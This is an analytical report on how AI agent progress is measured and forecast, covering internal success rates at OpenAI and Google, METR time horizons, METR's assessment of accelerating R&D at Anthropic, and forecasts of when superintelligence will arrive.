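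People who defend AI's record in real work often argue the opposite, that staff hand over harder tasks as models get better, so the success rate understates progress. OpenAI's September post gives some support to both views. It reports that staff now delegate longer and higher-level tasks more often. But technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work agents do best, also grew notably as a share of the agents' output between January and August. Success rates for a fixed set of tasks would show which effect is larger.

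OpenAI's staff value the agents far more than a 46% success rate might suggest. In one survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. In another, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae. In both surveys, people who build the product were answering hypothetical questions, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be.

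An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. On a task that would take a researcher three hours, a 46% chance of success saves 83 minutes on average, before counting the time spent checking the result. The researcher gains about an hour if checking takes 20 minutes, but loses 37 minutes if it takes two hours. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so the gain probably varies a lot from task to task.

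Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's overall conclusions are more restrained than OpenAI's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the whole process has not sped up significantly.

### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these internal results with time horizons projected from benchmarks. It puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. It finds that the benchmark projections are 33 and 41 times as long, which works out to about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google.

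OpenAI's published success rates offer a rough check on Naam's 16 minutes. If the two groups of tasks are represented by their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve through October's 46% and 35% has a slope of about 0.46. The curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, since Naam had more of OpenAI's data and adjusted it upwards, but his figure is clearly in the right range.

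The 80% horizon is very sensitive to small changes in the success rate on the longer tasks. If that rate had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would hardly change, staying between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes. The 80% horizon is extrapolated from tasks on which agents mostly fail, so estimating it more precisely would require data on shorter tasks.

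Another weakness is that METR didn't measure the projected horizons. Naam calculated them with a rule that describes older models, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. These smaller ratios are probably too low, because staff at both companies had newer models by October. A nine-hour projection is also close to the eight hours that METR's latest results would imply if leading models now have a 50% horizon of a working week and a typical slope.

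At 50% success the gap is smaller, since a 40-hour working week is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's October figures. The size of the gap therefore depends on the success rate as well as on the data, and 33 times is near the upper end of what the same evidence supports for OpenAI.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The two-point curve also shows slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon from the same curve rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The evidence that agents got much better at long tasks is much stronger than the evidence that their 80% horizon barely grew, because the 80% values are so sensitive to small errors.

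### What could explain the gap

A difference in whose time is measured could explain much of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a task it labels as 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold, so he considers it too small to explain the whole gap.

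Some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and for faulty tools, and he says the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions. If a tenth of the tasks behind OpenAI's October rates were impossible, the two-point curve for the remaining tasks would have an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes.

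The standard of success also differs. A program scores METR's tasks, and an agent can pass with code that a colleague would send back, whereas a researcher's request may count as a success only if the result was useful. In METR's maintainer study, judging the same work more strictly made the measured time horizon several times shorter. But OpenAI's classifier has to infer success from the records, and it may be more lenient than a maintainer.

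Agents at work also often lack context. METR writes its instructions so that a newcomer can do the task, while a researcher giving an agent a task may leave out what any colleague would know, such as which of three data sets is current. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores fell when GDPval's instructions contained less background, but nobody has measured what share of agents' failures inside OpenAI or Google comes from missing context.

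Real tasks are also messier than METR's, and this is the oldest complaint about the time horizon. Witkin points out that METR's tasks never involve working with or against other agents, and their environments rarely change unless the agent changes them. He argues that METR's headline result should have been its finding that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of its tasks, excluding those of under a minute.

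A success rate alone can't show how much messiness lowers performance, because it also depends on how long the tasks are. The models in that test date from early 2025 or before. METR's reply that success rose at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks is compatible with Witkin's objection, which is about the level of success rather than the trend. Witkin also found that 11 of the 35 task families he could check had public solutions. An employee's private code has no public solutions, so METR's tasks might be easier for models than equally long work inside a company.

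A more basic problem is that METR's tasks aren't a sample of any defined body of work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR has no rigid criteria for choosing them. METR can't calculate how far its tasks may differ from software work as a whole, as a pollster can for a sample of voters and the electorate, because nobody has listed the tasks that "software work" covers or how often each occurs.

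Marcus adds that an engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months. In May 2026 he predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2, a later model from the same company, had passed 40%, so his general point about how test results transfer to real work held up better than the limit his prediction implied.

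Choosing what to do and judging the result may be harder for AI agents than dealing with messiness. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions, whose answers the models couldn't have seen, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

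Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. An agent that satisfied the authors three times in four would still fail both cases about 6% of the time. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the cases do show that an agent can complete every technical step of a research project and still not produce research that a specialist accepts. This agrees with METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations.

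### Which parts of the gap are measured

Researchers have measured the effect of a stricter judge directly, by comparing judgments of the same code, but only on 95 issues and with models from 2024 and 2025. METR has measured the difference between newcomers and maintainers on even fewer issues. OpenAI also measured low success rates, but an AI system estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the attempt succeeded.

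Together, the two effects METR measured would be large enough to produce Naam's gap. A stricter judge shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 5 in the worked example above, and newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the effects are independent, they multiply to between 12 and 88, a range that includes both 33 and 41. Messier tasks and missing context may well contribute, but they aren't needed to explain the gap. They could still be the main cause, because METR's measurements come from other projects and other models.

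How much each cause contributes inside OpenAI and Google is therefore conjecture, and so is the claim that the gap will keep widening. OpenAI could easily test whether its classifier and METR measure task length differently by running the classifier on METR's already-timed tasks. If it estimated 20 minutes for tasks that took METR's contractors three hours, much of the gap would come from different measures of how long work takes people, rather than from differences in what AI can do.

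## Whether progress has sped up and how far the trend can be extended

Most AI forecasts extend a measured trend, so they depend on which years of data the forecaster uses. In METR's January 2026 estimates, time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

### Testing for a change of rate

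A common test compares a straight line with a line that can bend once. If *y* is a model's score (or the logarithm of its horizon) and *t* is its date, the bent line is

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − *t*0)

The slope is *b* before the date *t*0 and *b* + *c* after it. The line is straight if *c* is zero, so a bent line can never fit worse than a straight one. The bend is worth including only if it improves the fit enough to justify two extra parameters, *c* and *t*0.

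A straight line through the seven models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in the ECI table above, all from one edition of Epoch AI's data, rises by 12.2 points a year, and its squared errors add up to 77. Adding a bend in June 2024 reduces that total to 14. The bent line scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (12.7 against 20.7, where lower is better), but worse on AICc, which has a much harsher penalty for small samples (75 against 31). Seven models are too few to settle whether the trend changed.

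The seven models are even weaker evidence for the size of the change. The bent line rises by 4.6 points a year before June 2024 and 15.7 after, a 3.4-fold speed-up. But GPT-4 is the only model from before the bend. If its true ECI were at the bottom of its 90% interval, the speed-up would be 1.8-fold, and at the top it would be more than tenfold.

Epoch AI, which has data on far more models, found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. A later edition dates the change to September 2024 and puts the rate since then at 14 points a year. The recent rate is nearly the same with either date, so this speed-up looks fairly solid.

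The time horizon trend is more sensitive to the starting point. On METR's larger suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6 minutes. The doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.5 is 5.0 months when measured from the March version, but 3.8 months when measured from the November version, because the later start leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely grew.

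Stretching part of the ECI's scale can create or remove a bend in its trend. METR's time horizons, which use a different scale, also rose faster after 2024, so the speed-up is less likely to be an artefact of the ECI.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves, not just a steady trend with one bend, fit METR's results about equally well. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours today and the next doubling will take 4 months. On one curve, every doubling takes 4 months. On another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A year ago the two curves differed by a factor of only 1.4, less than the error in a typical horizon estimate, but two years from now they will differ by a factor of 6.5.

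### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually see a model only when a company releases it, but in 2026 Anthropic also let METR look at its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR saw benchmark scores, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews.

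METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is METR's overall judgement. A narrower calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

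In an earlier version of this calculation, the estimated speed-up depended heavily on the date chosen for the bend. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated the change in slope for several possible dates. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, a post on GreaterWrong, reports two of these estimates. Placing the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Placing it at Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later, gave a factor of 4.28, because the new slope then depended almost entirely on Mythos.

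By November METR had more models to plot after the bend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to the blogger thezvi, these raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Unreleased models can make a trend too steep if a chart dates them by the end of training but dates public models by release. At 29 points a year, a two-month mismatch amounts to almost five points.

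METR also tried other sets of models and other statistical methods, and its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, METR got 1.4. It suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

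### Other readings of the same scores

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks Mythos may have been a one-off jump, because it came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models and such runs usually bring a sudden gain. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports that Ord's reading leaves a lasting speed-up of only about 1.4 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that it fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. A jump with no change in slope fits worse, and METR argues against it. The later models help distinguish these readings by showing whether progress stayed faster after the jump.

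In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the usual explanation, that AI agents caused it. The ECI trend steepened in 2024 because of OpenAI's results, while Anthropic's own trend didn't steepen until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about twofold. Anthropic's change may therefore simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to help much.

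If Anthropic was only catching up, the best score across all companies should not have started rising faster. The evidence on this is mixed. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the highest ECI score rose at 15.7 points a year, close to the trend since 2024. Extending the period to Claude Fable 5.2 in November gives 19 points a year. The difference comes entirely from one model, so it will take a few more releases to tell whether the best score is rising faster.

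METR's time horizons don't show a second doubling of the pace either. Under Epoch AI's old rule that five ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November update corresponds to about 17 points a year, compared with about 29 for Anthropic's internal rate. These figures cover different models and periods, and the rule may no longer hold, but the public evidence for a speed-up across the industry is clearly weaker than the private evidence for one at Anthropic.

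### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. For example, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would account for about 40% of current progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports that METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted. The speed-up also began around when Claude could first write code for hours without help. This is only weak evidence that Claude's coding contributed, because large-scale reinforcement learning would have improved Claude's coding and its test scores at the same time.

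Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code per day in spring 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

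A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. METR's 80% implies that AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, or about 1.7-fold. By the bottleneck formula from the previous section, that could happen if AI made 44% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar doubt about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally willing to give up AI in exchange for staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, which the post calls very unlikely.

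### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and the researchers who saw it disagreed about what it meant.

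Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing them, but withholding them makes it hard for critics to respond. Ord objects to the test scores, but Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replies that those scores weren't METR's main reason, and nobody outside can examine the main reason.

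Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, and in September the company found no sustained doubling. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers behind the August report, which is indistinguishable from 2 with data this noisy. METR, which also reviewed a private version of the report, still says the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

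The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has tied safety measures to it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that, to meet the company's threshold, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already met it. Anthropic wrote in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that a later version says it has done so.

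Like most benchmarks, AECI also has the weakness of covering tasks that are easy to check. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if AECI misses some real-world gains, or if AI has begun to automate more of the research since the data were collected.

### Extending the line

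Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *T* months, the wait is

*T*·log2(167/*h*)

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. From 16 to 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings, which take 12 months at 3.6 months each and 24 months at 7 months each. The forecast is therefore March 2027 or March 2028, depending on which trend continues. If the starting horizon is also wrong by a factor of two, the range is much wider:

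| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 months | 22 months | 31 months |
| 16 hours | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 32 hours | 9 months | 12 months | 17 months |

These waits end between December 2026 and October 2028. METR's November results suggest that the early dates are more likely. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, a month-long horizon was 2.1 doublings away and would arrive between spring and late autumn of 2027.

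An error of one doubling in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by *T* months however distant the target is, but an error in *T* is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the target. If *T* is 5 months, give or take 1.2, that uncertainty becomes 4 months in a forecast for month-long tasks and more than 8 months in one for year-long tasks (2,000 hours). Better measurements of today's models would therefore improve near forecasts much more than distant ones.

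The required success rate can matter as much as either. With a typical slope, the November results would imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which would have to double 4.4 times to reach a month. Counting from September 2026, that would take until January 2028 at the faster rate and spring 2029 at the slower one. All these dates are for tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and checkable results.

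### What could slow the trend

The growth of computing power has to slow at some point. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, reaching roughly 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, with electricity and the supply of chips as the tightest limits. Money is also a limit. If chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year, spending must rise 2.9-fold a year to sustain fourfold growth, and a $10 billion training budget would become about $230 billion after three years.

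METR found that training compute didn't start growing faster, so compute can't explain the speed-up. But compute was still growing, and progress might slow a lot if that growth stopped.

Reinforcement learning may run into a limit sooner. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. In a hypothetical case, if a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 20%, reinforcement learning gets 40 times as much compute. If total compute grows fourfold again and the share rises from 20% to 40%, it gets only eight times as much. After that, it can grow hardly faster than the total. METR's November results show no such slowdown so far, although the horizons of the newest models are the least certain.

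METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, data or the compute needed for experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Companies could also choose to slow down, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September, while METR was still investigating.

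### What could speed it up

If AI makes research faster, better AI should make it faster still. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three. After the first year, the periods (6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to only 12 months, so someone who starts with a twofold speed-up can project superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra calls her own extrapolation of this kind "naive".

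The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each such block of progress doubles the pace again. If each block instead multiplies the pace by *g*, the remaining periods add up to 12/(*g* − 1) months, which is 12 months for *g* = 2, 30 months for 1.4 and 60 months for 1.2. If new ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, *g* is 1 and the acceleration stops.

Two data points can't determine *g*. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. A feedback loop can still run through human researchers who use AI, but the researchers then limit its speed.

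### How past forecasts turned out

In 2021, forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted what the best score on the MATH benchmark would be in June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast from January 2026 was more accurate. She expected the best time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. At the current rate, going from 24 to 40 hours takes less than three months. Her error in time was small because she was forecasting less than a year ahead, on a measure with a steady trend.

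The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record on other topics) expected it in 2035. AI won gold in 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

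*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the main example of a forecast that was too fast. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events predicted to take two years would take just over three. But METR found a speedup in AI research at Anthropic as large as the one the scenario placed in early 2027, so on that measure actual progress may be a few months ahead of the scenario.

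These cases don't justify adjusting every forecast toward faster progress. Three of them concern benchmarks, which developers try to beat, and famous misses are easier to find than forecasts that were roughly right. Forecasts about physical uses of AI, such as Urmson's for driverless cars, have often been too optimistic.

### The forecasts of late 2026

METR's report changed the views of several people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that earlier in 2026 he thought AI probably hadn't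 made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. He now extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI decades later than this. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel's definition is demanding because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A stricter definition alone can hardly account for a two-decade gap, but the panel also answered before METR's report.

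Naam rejects the short forecasts for a different reason. He doesn't dispute that benchmark scores are rising quickly, but thinks forecasters should extend the trend in records of real work inside AI companies, where he finds much shorter horizons and slower growth. He also says that nobody can yet make the same comparison for Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, because it hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's.
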